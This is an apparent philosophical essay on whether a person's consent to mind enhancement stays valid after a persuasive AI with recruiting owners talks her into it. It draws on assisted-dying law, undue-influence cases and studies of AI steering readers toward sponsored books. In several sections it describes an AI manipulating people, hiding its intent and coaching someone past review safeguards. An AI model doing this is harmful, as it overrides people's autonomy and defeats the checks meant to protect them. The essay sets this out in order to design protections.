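The Australian state of Victoria has let terminally ill adults get medical help to die since 2019, but doctors may not bring the subject up, so the patient has to ask. White, Jeanneret and Willmott (2023), in *Barriers to connecting with the voluntary assisted dying system in Victoria, Australia*, explain that the ban was meant to prevent coercion and undue influence, and that South Australia and New Zealand later copied it.

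White and colleagues interviewed 33 people, all but one of them family carers, about the experiences of 28 patients. Some patients may wait for their doctors to mention assisted dying while the law forbids the doctors to do so. Others ask in words that don't count as a request. One man with cancer asked whether someone could just give him a needle, and the hospital doctors treated it almost as a joke. He went from doctor to doctor before one of them understood and put him in touch with the right person. The study probably understates the problem, because nearly all its patients eventually entered the assisted dying system.

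Victoria is dropping the ban. The Premier of Victoria's *A Vote For Compassion And Dignity As VAD Laws Pass* (2025) announced the change after a review found that the service was working safely but hard to access. The ban stays in force until 19 April 2027, according to the Victorian Department of Health's *Upcoming changes to voluntary assisted dying*. Doctors, nurses and psychologists may then raise assisted dying, but only while discussing end-of-life care. A doctor who does so must take reasonable steps to make sure the patient also knows about other treatments and palliative care, and their likely outcomes (Aroozoo, Florence and colleagues, *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill 2025*, 2025).

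It is unclear whether the ban ever prevented undue influence. In *Health care providers’ early experiences of assisted dying in Aotearoa New Zealand*, one practitioner found the New Zealand version reassuring because every request had to come from the patient. Another thought the law was contradictory because it relies on clinicians to detect coercion by families, yet restricts them in case they coerce patients themselves.

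That complaint is fair for doctors but hardly applies to an AI whose owners want recruits. The ban would also do less harm in the valley, where everyone knows that enhancement exists. A dying patient, by contrast, may not know that assisted dying is legal and has little time to find out. So the valley has good reason to bar anyone with a stake in enhancement from raising it with a refuser. Any plain expression of interest from Mara should be enough to start the procedure, to avoid Victoria's problem with wording. A neutral office should handle the procedure.

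The office could also send every adult one short, fixed letter explaining how to ask. In *Potential living kidney donors' positive experiences of an information letter from healthcare* (2022), people who had received a letter about giving a kidney to someone they knew said it didn't make them feel pressured, whether or not they were willing to donate. A fixed letter is very different from a conversation with a persuasive AI because it isn't tailored to its reader.

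### How often anyone may ask

Suppose a person has refused enhancement and would not want it on reflection, but each approach has a 2 percent chance of getting a yes. If the approaches are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 45 percent for 30 approaches and 87 percent for 100.

Asking repeatedly also makes a yes less informative. Suppose people who would want enhancement on reflection say yes to 30 percent of approaches. The last column below shows how many times more likely they are to have said yes at least once than people who would not want it on reflection.

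| Approaches | Would want it, and have said yes | Would not want it, but have said yes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 15 |
| 5 | 83% | 10% | 8.7 |
| 30 | almost 100% | 45% | 2.2 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 87% | 1.2 |

A yes to a weak persuader is strong evidence of what the person would want if it comes after one attempt, but almost no evidence if it comes after 100, even though the persuader has become no stronger.

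Real approaches are not independent. If half of the reluctant refusers could never be persuaded and the other half had a 4 percent chance of giving in each time, 30 approaches would succeed with 35 percent of the whole group and 100 with 49 percent. But an AI that learned from each refusal would do better than the formula predicts.

With the original figures, a designer who wanted to keep the total chance below 5 percent could allow only two approaches in a lifetime. The limit would have to cover everyone who asks on the neighbours' behalf, or fifty recruiters could ask twice each. It is simpler to forbid such approaches and let the refuser ask as many questions as she likes.

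By the same arithmetic, repeated confirmation can also block people who have truly changed their minds. If the procedure makes Mara confirm her request five times, and each time there is a 5 percent chance that she fails to do so because she is ill, discouraged or having a bad week, she has a 23 percent chance of failing at least once. A missed confirmation should therefore delay her request without cancelling it.

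### Silence and waiting

Someone who refuses enhancement or migration and then says nothing should always stay as she is. Her refusal doesn't expire, and she doesn't consent by failing to answer a letter saying the clinic will book her in unless she objects. The same rule should apply if she asks for the procedure and then goes silent. *Too much safety?* (2020) describes Victoria's process for voluntary assisted dying, in which a patient must make at least three formal requests, two senior doctors must assess her, and the state's health department must approve. If she asks once and then says nothing more, the process goes no further.

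Even approval should not set a date for the operation. Denton (2026), who founded an Australian group that campaigns for assisted dying, told the National Press Club that about a third of people who complete the application never go through with an assisted death. Some lose the capacity to decide, but for most, Denton said, knowing they have the choice is enough. Some refusers might feel the same about enhancement. If a clinic booked the operation as soon as it was approved, they would find it harder to leave the choice open.

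Denton also said that up to 40 percent of applicants don't complete the application, many because they started too late and others because the barriers were too high. So a high drop-out rate doesn't prove that a procedure is catching mistakes.

In Victoria, at least nine days must pass between the first and final requests, and the 2027 reform cuts this to five. A bad mood may pass in nine days, but in the experiments described earlier, some of the AI's influence lasted for months. A year would be a more sensible wait for someone in good health. The neighbours' AI must not contact Mara during that year, because contact could renew the effect. If it does contact her, the wait should start again.

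Waiting has drawbacks even for people who are sure. *Twenty Years of Unspecified Kidney Donation* (2023), which reports on people who gave a kidney to a stranger, describes one donor who had passed every test and felt stalled while so many patients needed a kidney. A refuser with a fatal illness can't wait a year. Victoria lets doctors shorten its waiting period for patients who are likely to die before it ends, and a procedure for refusers needs a similar exception, with closer checks to make up for the shorter wait.

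A waiting period protects only against influence that fades. If three weeks with the AI changed whom Mara confides in and what she thinks about every morning, she may be more certain after a year of waiting than she was at the start.

### An adviser of her own

American hospitals must provide an independent advocate for anyone who offers to donate an organ while alive. The rest of the transplant team has good reason to want the operation to go ahead. In *Decision making around living and deceased donor kidney transplantation* (2012), 10 percent of living donors reported social pressure from their families and 25 percent reported it from doctors. One donor recalled a doctor saying that the patient would die without a kidney.

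Under a policy that took effect at the University of Toledo in December 2025, the advocate works separately from the transplant team and interviews the donor before the medical evaluation. The advocate also represents the donor at donor selection meetings and can complain to the ethics committee. American transplant rules require hospitals to let donors withdraw confidentially, so a man who doesn't want to give his brother a kidney doesn't have to tell him. Mara should have the same protection. If she withdraws, her enhanced friends need to know only that the operation isn't going ahead.

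There is little evidence on whether advocates improve decisions. The American Society of Transplantation's *The independent living donor advocate* (2015) notes that the regulations don't clearly define the role and that hospitals have interpreted it differently. Vittone and Crowell (2021), in *Ethical Challenges in Independent Living Donor Advocacy*, surveyed 34 advocates, who ranked protecting the donor above advocating for the donor. Knight, in *Transplant Trial Watch* (2024), summarises a review of studies of kidney donors. Few donors reported regret in questionnaires, but their accounts in interviews were more mixed, and some felt abandoned after donating. The review did not compare donors who had an advocate with donors who didn't, so the low regret may have nothing to do with advocates.

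Mara's advocate should be someone she chose before the AI contacted her and who has never talked to the AI. The advocate's pay must not depend on Mara's answer. The survey of donor advocates suggests that people in this role may become protectors, and a protective advocate could block everyone who first refuses and then changes her mind. It would be safer to let the advocate pause the procedure for a few months, giving reasons that an outside panel can examine, but not stop it permanently or consent for Mara.

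The advocate would also check that Mara can explain in her own words what she would lose. This would detect ignorance but not skilful persuasion, since a good persuader may leave her well informed.

### Trying it first

A reversible trial would let Mara learn some of what she can't learn from any description. Migration is easy to try. She could live among enhanced people for six months without being enhanced herself, provided the valley community keeps her house for her and her hosts agree not to recruit her.

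People with chronic pain who are considering a spinal cord stimulator also usually have a trial with temporary leads for several days first. In a British experiment published in 2020, Eldabe and colleagues randomly assigned 105 patients to have such a trial or to go straight to the implant, and the trial didn't lead to better pain relief. The experiment didn't measure the quality of the patients' consent, but it is a reason not to assume that a trial must help.

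A temporary enhancement would raise a harder problem, because it would change the person who judges it. If Mara decides at the end of the trial, while still enhanced, she will probably stay enhanced. She may be right, but the unenhanced Mara, who agreed only to a trial, will have had no further say. If she has to return to her old mind before deciding, she may remember that everything was wonderful but not why. She might also miss it so badly that she would agree to anything to get it back.

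She could leave herself a message while enhanced. But her enhanced self would be far more capable than she is and would know her extremely well, so the message would need the same precautions as a letter from the neighbours' AI. A trial is therefore a good test of migration but a doubtful test of enhancement. If someone tries enhancement, returns to her old mind and still says no a year later, that is strong evidence of what she wants, but a yes would be weaker evidence.

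### Exchanging the speakers

An exchange test would check directly whether the persuader controlled the answer. It compares how often a person says yes after an able speaker argues for enhancement with how often she says yes after an equally able speaker argues against it.

Suppose Mara would accept 95 percent of the time after hearing the first speaker and 6 percent of the time after hearing the opponent. The choice of speaker then changes her answer in at least 89 cases out of 100, so whoever chooses the speaker largely decides for her. If the figures are 72 and 65 percent, her answer depends mostly on her and partly on chance.

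The speaker can have a large influence even when the gap is small, because some people react against whoever is talking to them. With figures of 72 and 65 percent, 35 percent of people could be saying yes only to the speaker in favour, 28 percent only to the opponent, and 37 percent to both. The speaker would then determine the answer in 63 percent of cases, although the gap is only 7 points. The test would also miss any slant that the two speakers share. If both assume that a longer life is better, swapping them won't show how much that assumption influenced her.

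Nobody can run this test on a single ordinary person like Mara, because hearing the first speaker would change how she responds to the second. Even without that problem, two conversations would produce only two answers, and the test requires percentages.

Making copies of Mara and having one conversation with each would solve this, if it were possible. But making a copy that thinks as she does would probably mean uploading her, so the researchers would have to do what she had refused to find out whether she now agreed to it. Each copy would presumably also be a person with her own claim to go on living. If 95 copies want enhancement and five want to go home to the valley, somebody has to provide for all of them, and deleting them afterwards looks a lot like killing.

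A cruder simulation might avoid creating a person, but the less it resembles Mara, the less we can learn about her from its answers. An accurate simulation would also be dangerous to keep, because a persuader could practise on it.

The remaining option is to test volunteers who resemble Mara. With 100 volunteers per speaker, the margin of error on a 7-point gap is about 13 points, and even with 1,000 each it is about 4. Tests of this size could expose a speaker who wins 95 percent of the time, but a valley of 4,000 people could hardly supply enough volunteers to measure anything subtler. Group results also don't show how any one person would respond. A gap of 7 points might mean that 93 volunteers in 100 had made up their minds and the other seven would agree with anyone, and Mara could be one of the seven.

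Some time into the wait after Mara says yes, she could talk with thoughtful human opponents, which would show whether her yes survives ordinary disagreement. This seems more useful than doing half of the test by sending her an opponent as persuasive as the first superhuman speaker. If that opponent can also persuade 99 people in 100, nearly everyone will go back to refusing, including those who would have wanted enhancement on reflection, and the decision will again depend on a superhuman speaker.

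### What she would want on reflection

Someone could instead estimate Mara's extrapolated preference. The estimate could replace her consent, override her refusal, or serve as a check on consent she has given. Only the last use is acceptable.

*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) discusses an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. It seems permissible to treat her because she would agree if she were awake. One objection is that consent changes what is permissible only if it is actually given, so hypothetical consent is no more use than hypothetical water is to someone who is thirsty. Another objection is that hypothetical consent isn't needed to justify the transfusion. The patient would agree because, for instance, she wants to live, and that wish already justifies treating her.

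To the second objection, Enoch replies that the patient might have agreed out of fear of death, a duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If treating her is permissible in all these cases, and impermissible when she would have said no, then the fact that she would have agreed matters.

Enoch thinks the answer to the first objection depends on why actual consent matters in a given case. One reason is nonalienation, which roughly means that what happens to a person should fit her deep commitments. Another is sovereignty, or having the final say. An estimate of what someone would agree to can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty, so it can't replace Mara's yes. She is awake and able to answer, and acting on an estimate would take the decision away from her even if the estimate were correct.

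Enoch also compares two patients who refuse a transfusion. One is afraid of needles and may see his fear as something to overcome. The other is a Christian Scientist whose religious commitment is part of who she is. Overriding her refusal is an assault on her self in a way that overriding his is not, and Enoch thinks this is true even if she would be perfectly happy about the transfusion afterwards. If neighbours are sure that people who refuse enhancement or migration will later be grateful for it, those people can reply with this point.

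However, Enoch leaves open whether doctors may sometimes treat the man with the needle phobia against his will. An enhanced community could exploit this by classifying Mara's ten years of refusal as a fear of surgery. Enoch is stricter about sex, where no claim about what someone would have agreed to can override her refusal. Enhancement should follow the same rule, because it alters the mind that is refusing, and because the people best able to estimate what Mara would want probably want her to agree. Her refusal should therefore bind everyone, whatever they think she would want, and even if it rests on a fear she wishes she didn't have.

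If the estimate is used as a check, the person must actually say yes and the extrapolation must also be favourable. *Adversarially Robust Consent (ARC)* (2026), a reader's notes on a paper of the same name, sets out a strict version in which consent counts only if the person authorises the act, nobody has interfered with her, and she would still authorise it with all interference removed. Interference includes deception, coercion, dependency, distorted beliefs and the removal of her other options.

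The notes' claim that this doesn't require anyone to know the person's "true self" seems optimistic in Mara's case. If all three weeks of her conversations with the AI count as interference, then her ten-year refusal stands, and by that standard nobody could ever validly change her mind by talking to her. If only some of the conversation counts, somebody has to decide which parts, and people disagree about that.

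The check could still be useful. In the valley example, the AI gets a yes from 396 people who would want enhancement on reflection and 3,564 who would not. If the estimate of what each person would want is right nine times in ten for both groups, 356 people from each would pass, raising the share who would want enhancement from 10 percent to half. The estimate accounts for all of this improvement, but the yes is still necessary because without it nobody has Mara's permission.

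The estimate should draw on what Mara said and did before she met the AI, and the people making the estimate should have no stake in the answer. There may still be no single answer. Reading the same books in a different order might lead her to a different conclusion, and Paul Christiano accepts that any particular process of reflection could get a person's real preferences wrong. If several reasonable ways of extrapolating her preferences disagree, the result shouldn't count as favourable.

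An unfavourable estimate lets strangers veto an adult's decision about her own mind, and a permanent veto is hard to justify. One compromise is for an unfavourable estimate to extend the wait, say from one year to three, and then let her decide. People whom the estimate got wrong could then go ahead, but so could anyone the AI had manipulated who was still persuaded after three years.

### Separating reflection from the contest

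Christiano's more ambitious remedy is to decouple deliberation from competition. Deliberation here means working out what we want, including by learning from one another. Competition covers making money, winning elections, running advertisements and fighting wars. He worries that competition will speed up as AI systems take part in it, and that people will end up with whatever views help them win. In his proposal, trustworthy AIs compete on people's behalf and keep them safe, so that people can think at their own pace and reach conclusions that don't depend on who is winning.

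This suggests an extra condition for Mara's year of waiting. Nothing she needs should depend on her answer or on how quickly she gives it. Her medical care, her house and, if she wants it, her place in the enhanced community should still be there at the end of the year. An offer that expires in March would connect her reflection to the contest again.

Persuasion is the hardest part to handle, as Christiano admits, because it belongs to both activities. People need to hear good arguments from those who believe them, but the same conversations give each side a chance to manipulate the other. They also give people a reason to become smarter faster, either to manipulate others or to protect themselves. A refuser might accept enhancement just so that nobody could talk her into things. Her reason would be real, but her neighbours would have created it. A fair procedure would offer her protection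 that didn't require enhancement.

Christiano suggests that people could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, or agree early on not to manipulate each other. Two parties will accept fairer terms while neither knows which of them will be stronger. The valley should therefore settle its procedure with its neighbours before their AI can persuade almost everyone, because after that it will be negotiating with the AI.

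Competition sometimes exposes bad thinking, so a community separated from it can stay wrong for a long time. Wei Dai is more pessimistic than Christiano and asks whether people have ever deliberated well without outside pressure. The danger is smaller for one person's decision, because a year among sensible friends is unlikely to ruin her judgment. But if those friends all refuse enhancement, the year will hardly be neutral, so she has a reason to spend part of it elsewhere.

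### Binding a later self

Before she talks to the AI, Mara could commit herself to a year's wait, as Nozick would allow. Ordinary advance directives are a poor model because a competent patient can cancel hers at any time, and Mara would still be competent after three weeks with the AI.

Psychiatry offers a closer parallel. In the Netherlands, people with recurring mental illness can sign directives that authorise treatment even if they object during a later episode. In 2016, de Jong and colleagues pooled four randomised trials and found that advance statements about psychiatric care reduced compulsory admissions by 23 percent. However, such statements mostly record a patient's wishes without binding her, so the trials provide little evidence about holding people to a commitment they want to escape.

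While fully competent, British gamblers can use a scheme called GAMSTOP to bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and they can't cancel early. Someone who refuses enhancement could commit herself to a waiting period in the same way, and cancelling the commitment would take at least as long as the wait itself. If she could cancel in an afternoon, the AI would first argue for cancelling and then argue for enhancement.

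A patient persuader can still get around a slow cancellation. The AI can persuade Mara to cancel, wait out the year and then ask for her consent. It might not mention enhancement in the first conversation, and only suggest that a free person shouldn't be bound by what she thought at thirty. A ban on contact would help only if it also covered conversations like that one.

Giving someone else the power to cancel a commitment leaves it vulnerable to manipulation of that person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. Because he expects to lose his ideals, he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. If Mara gives her sister the same role, the AI has a reason to manipulate her sister. And if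 Mara sincerely and sensibly changes her mind but her sister refuses to cancel, the commitment seriously wrongs Mara.

The rest of the procedure has the same weakness, because a persuader who knows the rules can prepare someone to pass. It can get Mara to make the first request, so that nobody else appears to have raised the subject, and rehearse her answers to the advocate's questions with her. It can choose reasons that will still move her in a year over ones that would work faster, and warn her that the advocate will try to frighten her. Keeping the rules secret would be unfair to honest applicants, and they probably wouldn't stay secret.

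Varying the questions and keeping a record of every contact would make it harder for the AI to prepare someone. The ban on contact helps more, because the AI can't prepare someone it has never spoken to. Mara had already talked to it for three weeks before any procedure began, so for her these steps would do little more than cause a delay.

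## Judging a consent that has already been given

Mara consented before any procedure began, and someone now has to decide whether her consent is valid. English judges have faced a similar problem since at least 1807. Under the law of undue influence, they can undo a gift or contract if a stronger party talked a weaker one into it.

### Undue influence

In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the House of Lords decided eight appeals in which a wife had put up her home as security for her husband's business debts. In seven, a bank was trying to enforce the security, and the wife said her husband had used undue influence to get her signature. In the eighth, a wife was claiming damages from the solicitor who had advised her. Hill's *Undue Influence* (2025) still lists the decision among the leading cases.

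The judges asked how the wife had come to intend the transaction. Influence is undue if it would be unfair to treat the resulting consent as an expression of her free will, and they thought a more precise test was impossible. Actual undue influence involves overt pressure, such as unlawful threats, and the person alleging it has to prove it. But someone can also take unfair advantage of a person who trusts or depends on him without doing anything a witness would notice.

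Courts handle that second kind of case with a presumption. The complainant must show that she trusted the other party, or that he had gained ascendancy over her, and that ordinary motives don't readily explain the transaction. The stronger party must then produce evidence that he didn't abuse his influence. A Christmas present needs no explanation, but the more a transaction disadvantages the weaker party, the stronger the explanation has to be.

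In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a case rather like Mara's, Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood and gave all her property to its head, Miss Skinner. *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence* (Ridge, 2003) recounts that the judges agreed Miss Skinner had behaved with complete propriety and gained nothing personally. They presumed undue influence anyway, because Miss Allcard had promised obedience and agreed not to consult outsiders without permission. One judge explained that courts had to protect people from spiritual influence even where nobody could prove that anyone had used it.

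If Mara came to trust the AI, both parts of the test fit her case, since she agreed to give up a way of life she had defended for ten years. The neighbours would then have to show that her consent was full, free and informed, according to the judgment in *Moursi v Doherty* (2019), under which the stronger party also has a duty of candour. Arguing that Mara would have agreed eventually would not be a defence. *Undue Influence* (2002), a note on Etridge, reports a later ruling that a complainant need not prove she would have refused but for the influence.

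### Why independent advice may not be enough

Under Etridge, a bank must take precautions whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, even if it knows nothing about the marriage. Usually a solicitor meets her without her husband, explains what she could lose and tells her that the choice is hers. A surgeon, like the bank, relies on consent that somebody else obtained, and should take precautions whenever someone who had refused enhancement agrees to it after talking to an AI whose owners want recruits.

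Independent legal advice carries over badly to superhuman persuasion. It is the usual way to rebut the presumption of undue influence, but the House of Lords recognised that an hour with an outsider may not free someone from a husband's or a priest's influence. A person can understand a transaction fully and still be under someone's influence, so a court must ask whether the advice had "an emancipating effect". The judges also doubted that solicitors could usefully investigate whether a husband had pressured his wife. A solicitor may not veto the wife's decision, but should stop acting for her if someone is obviously doing her a grievous wrong.

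In Miss Allcard's case, the trial judge thought she would have seen any advice against the gift as a temptation from the devil and rejected it, but the lack of advice still counted against the sisterhood. If a meeting with a solicitor were enough to validate Mara's consent, the neighbours would arrange one for every recruit. Advice should count for little unless advisers can show that they sometimes free people from this AI's influence.

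### The evidence

Someone reviewing Mara's consent would want the following.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Records of every contact, including the AI's contact with her friends | Lies, omissions, and how often the AI raised the subject | Whether other true statements would have led her to say no |
| Her reasons for refusing, recorded before contact | Whether her new reasons answer the old ones | How far the valley shaped the old reasons |
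| What changed in her life, and when | Whether her doubts began before the AI, or after an illness or a death | Which of several changes caused the yes |
| Who gained from her yes | A motive to steer her | Influence by someone with nothing to gain |
| The AI's results with similar people | Whether it can win on either side | Whether Mara is an exception |
| Her own account | What she believes and wants now | How she came to want it |

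A reviewer should check the records for what Mara's AI neglected, by comparing how fully and warmly it described staying in the valley with how it described leaving. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a selection in which a fifth had been randomly marked as sponsored. When readers used a search engine that put sponsored books first, 22.4 percent chose one. When they used an AI instructed to promote those books, 61.2 percent did. The AI did best in conversations where it attached caveats to the other books or described them briefly and flatly.

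A record that looks balanced is only slightly reassuring, though. When the researchers told the AI to hide its intent, it treated the two groups of books more evenly, but 40.7 percent of readers still chose a sponsored one.

Mara's own account is weak evidence of whether she was influenced. When an AI openly pushed readers towards sponsored books, only 22.3 percent of them reported any bias. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked them that way. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that an AI changed people's decisions without any detectable change in how they rated it, so a lack of complaints is little evidence that an AI had no influence. But people did report feeling more influenced when the AI had tailored its advice to their circumstances, so it is still worth asking them whether they felt influenced. *Situating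 Vulnerability* (2026) argues that apparent consent is no evidence of autonomy, because such influence looks like consent from the outside.

### When the enhanced Mara is glad

Suppose the surgeon operates, and a year later the enhanced Mara says it was the best decision of her life. Her happiness matters, and it is some evidence that the operation was good for her, though even that is open to dispute. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that replaces someone's attachments and makes her happier, and suggests that taking it could still be worse for her if she would rather keep her current ones.

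Being glad afterwards can't make a person's earlier consent valid. *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025) describes a patient who agrees to have his broken nose repaired but refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon correctly predicts that the patient would love a new nose and gives him one anyway. The patient is delighted, but the surgeon has still seriously wronged him.

The neighbours might argue instead that her gladness is evidence of what she wanted all along. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) retells a story about an old French clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. Howard argues that we must compare this gladness with the attitudes the other choice would have produced. The son might have been just as glad if his father had left his legs alone. Mara might similarly have been glad to stay in the valley. *As Judged by Themselves*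 (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concludes that asking people to judge their own life-changing choices may settle nothing, because they might be happy either way.

In the book experiment, readers could swap their book for a dollar, and those the AI had steered kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the steering, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, but most of those who had kept it still did. Whether someone stood by a choice was therefore almost no evidence of whether the AI had steered it, although the stakes were tiny.

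*Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives later approval a larger role, proposing that an AI's influence on someone's preferences should have to be acceptable to that person after the change. This test would catch changes that people regret, but an AI could pass it by changing the person into someone who approves.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) proposes a test for government nudges. The test averages the values of a person's past, present and future selves, giving some weight to each, and requires that the average favour the nudge both before and after the change.

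The test can fail when the change produces extreme enthusiasm. Suppose Mara now values life in the valley at 12 and enhanced life at 2, and would keep those values if she stayed. Her enhanced self would value enhanced life at 1,000. Even if she gives that future self only 5 percent of the weight, enhancement scores 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1,000, or about 52, compared with 12 for staying. Pettigrew lets people give less weight to future selves they don't identify with, but at any fixed weight above zero, enhancement still scores higher if the future self values it enough.

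A serious objection to all of this is that people who are glad of their education came to approve of it partly through that education. If gladness never counts when the change produced it, nobody can endorse their own schooling, and Mara can't endorse the upbringing that made her a refuser. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) discusses a view on which learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, while unconscious changes to preferences are not. That view doesn't settle Mara's case, because she knew that she was changing her mind.

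A better answer is that education is justified because children have to grow up somehow and someone must choose for them, not because they are later glad of it. Mara, by contrast, was an adult with a life she had chosen. Education also leaves many people able to reject it, as former pupils of strict religious schools often do, so the approval of those who don't reject it carries some weight. If none of 10,000 enhanced people ever regretted the change, enhancement might be wonderful, or it might remove the capacity for regret, and we couldn't tell which from their gladness.

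Regret is more informative than gladness. Suppose 99.5 percent of people who had wanted enhancement all along are glad afterwards, compared with 97 percent of those whom an AI steered into it, and the rest regret it. The rates of gladness are then nearly the same, but regret is six times as common in the second group, at 3 percent rather than 0.5 percent.

### Withdrawal and remedy

Mara can change her mind until the operation begins. Sun discusses a real case in which a woman, Jessica, told her boyfriend to push her off a cliff on a rope swing if she couldn't bring herself to jump. At the edge she begged him not to. He pushed her, and afterwards she was glad. Sun argues that he wronged her, because consent to what others do to our bodies must always be revocable. Jessica couldn't know beforehand how she would feel at the edge. Even a person too frightened to think clearly has an interest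 in protecting her body, and her earlier self has no authority to waive that interest.

Any clause in which Mara gives up her right to back out is therefore void, and a surgeon who enhances her in stages must stop between stages if she asks. This doesn't rule out a commitment to wait a year, since waiting does nothing to her body. But Sun also thinks it wrong to withhold life-saving treatment from someone who wants it now, even if she once signed a directive refusing it. For similar reasons, a waiting period would be hard to defend if a dying refuser could have been saved without it.

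After an irreversible operation, Mara can still refuse further upgrades or copies of her mind, but she can't get her old mind back. Sun uses Bernard Williams's idea of a moral remainder, which is what someone still owes after overriding one obligation to meet another. Guilt and an apology can be fitting even if the person acted rightly overall. A careful surgeon who relied on consent that later proved invalid would owe Mara at least an apology and an honest account of what happened.

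The people who ran the AI would owe more. They should give Mara the full records, restore her house and her freedom to visit if they can, and pay for any partial reversal she asks for. They should also give up whatever they gained, so that they have no incentive to steer people. In Etridge, the House of Lords noted that a wife can claim damages from a solicitor who advises her negligently, and a careless reviewer should face the same risk. But nobody should try to reverse the enhancement against the enhanced Mara's will, because that would repeat the original wrong.

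Ordinary lawsuits would rarely enforce any of this, because people who are glad they were enhanced won't sue. In an Australian case that Ridge describes, Mrs Quek gave most of her property to her pastor and never changed her mind. After her death, her children persuaded a court to set the gifts aside. Enhancement needs a public body that can act without a complaint from the enhanced person. The AI's owners should also deposit money before any operation. Time limits should be generous, because Miss Allcard lost her case only by waiting too long to bring it.

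### Two kinds of mistake

Any review will make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people say yes to enhancement. The AI steered 700 of them, meaning they wouldn't want it without the AI's influence, and the other 300 have a settled wish for it. A review blocks 90 percent of the steered people and wrongly blocks 20 percent of those with a settled wish. It passes 70 + 240 = 310 people, 23 percent of whom were steered, and it blocks 60 people who have a settled wish.

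| Review | Steered people passed | Settled wishes blocked | Steered share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 700 | 0 | 70% |
| The review above | 70 | 60 | 23% |
| Stricter: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 50% | 7 | 150 | 4% |
| Reject everyone | 0 | 300 | None passed |

The best choice depends on how much worse it is to enhance a steered person than to block a settled wish. If wrongful enhancement is more than about 3.4 times as bad, rejecting everyone does less harm than the first review, because it prevents 70 wrongful enhancements while blocking another 240 people. The stricter review does less harm than either if wrongful enhancement is between about 1.4 and 21 times as bad.

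For a healthy person, wrongly allowing enhancement is usually much worse than wrongly blocking it, since she can apply again after a block but can't undo the operation. For someone who will die without enhancement, both mistakes are permanent, and blocking her may be the worse one. Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, argues that people have a right to decide for themselves whether to discover who they would become through a life-changing experience. A reviewer who blocks a settled wish interferes with that right. But Akhlaghi also holds that even rational persuasion can fail to respect it, so the AI may already have interfered with the right by persuading her.

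Letting people reapply gets more people approved in both groups, those with settled wishes and those who were steered. If everyone the first review blocked reapplied once, and the second review's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, only 12 people with settled wishes would remain blocked. But another 63 steered people would get through, for a total of 133. A second review therefore needs new evidence, such as evidence from a year without contact.

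How strict a review should be also depends on how many people the AI steers. If it had steered only 100 of the 1,000, the first review would block 270 people, 180 of whom had a settled wish. The judges in Etridge accepted a fairly light procedure partly because they presumed that only a small minority of wives were being wronged. That reasoning fails when most of those who consent were steered. Since nobody can look up who was steered, reviewers would have to estimate their error rates, perhaps by testing themselves on volunteers whom an AI had tried to steer in harmless decisions.

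The valley and its neighbours each want a particular answer, so neither should decide how to weigh the two mistakes. Refusers could decide this for themselves by recording, before any persuader reaches them, how cautious they want a reviewer to be. A panel from outside both communities, whose members had never talked to the AI, would then apply each person's instruction and explain its decision in writing. Mara left no instruction, so the panel would have to use a default.

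### The verdict on Mara

The main views disagree about whether her yes to enhancement is valid.

| View | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reasons never control anyone | Valid | A lie, or a missing fact that any reasonable person would want |
| Hidden influence invalidates consent | Valid if she knew the AI's aim and methods | Evidence that she took it for a neutral adviser |
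| Influence must not aim to give her faulty beliefs or feelings | Valid if the AI meant well | Evidence that it meant to mislead her |
| The persuader must not be able to win on either side | Invalid | Trials in which the AI can't persuade similar people to refuse |
| The law of undue influence, extended to enhancement | Presumed invalid | A convincing explanation from the neighbours |
| A persuader can wrong someone whose consent is valid | Possibly valid, though the AI may have wronged her | Proof that it controlled her decision |

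If the AI treated everyone in the valley as it treated Mara, nearly all of them would say yes to enhancement, though only one in ten would want it on reflection. Under the first three views, nearly all of these consents would be valid. A standard that accepts them all gives no protection to people who would refuse on reflection, so the fourth view is the better guide here. The presumption of undue influence is a sensible way to apply that view, because the neighbours have the records and can run the trials.

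The surgeon should therefore not operate on the basis of this consent. Mara may reasonably object that she is an adult who has heard good reasons and changed her mind. The surgeon can refuse without denying that she can make this decision, and she should be able to ask again after a year without contact with the AI. But passing the first review above wouldn't be enough, because with the valley's numbers, only 47 percent of the people who passed it would have a settled wish.

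Evidence from before the three weeks could decide the case. If her diary shows that she had doubts about refusing a year before she met the AI, and her new reasons address her old reasons for refusing, the panel should probably let her go ahead. If she were dying, the panel should accept weaker evidence and decide quickly.

Her consent to migration is different because she can come back. She may move now and live there unenhanced, as in a trial stay, provided the neighbours keep their AI away from her. If the surgeon has already enhanced her, the neighbours owe her the remedies above, even if she is glad of it, unless they can show that the AI didn't control her decision.
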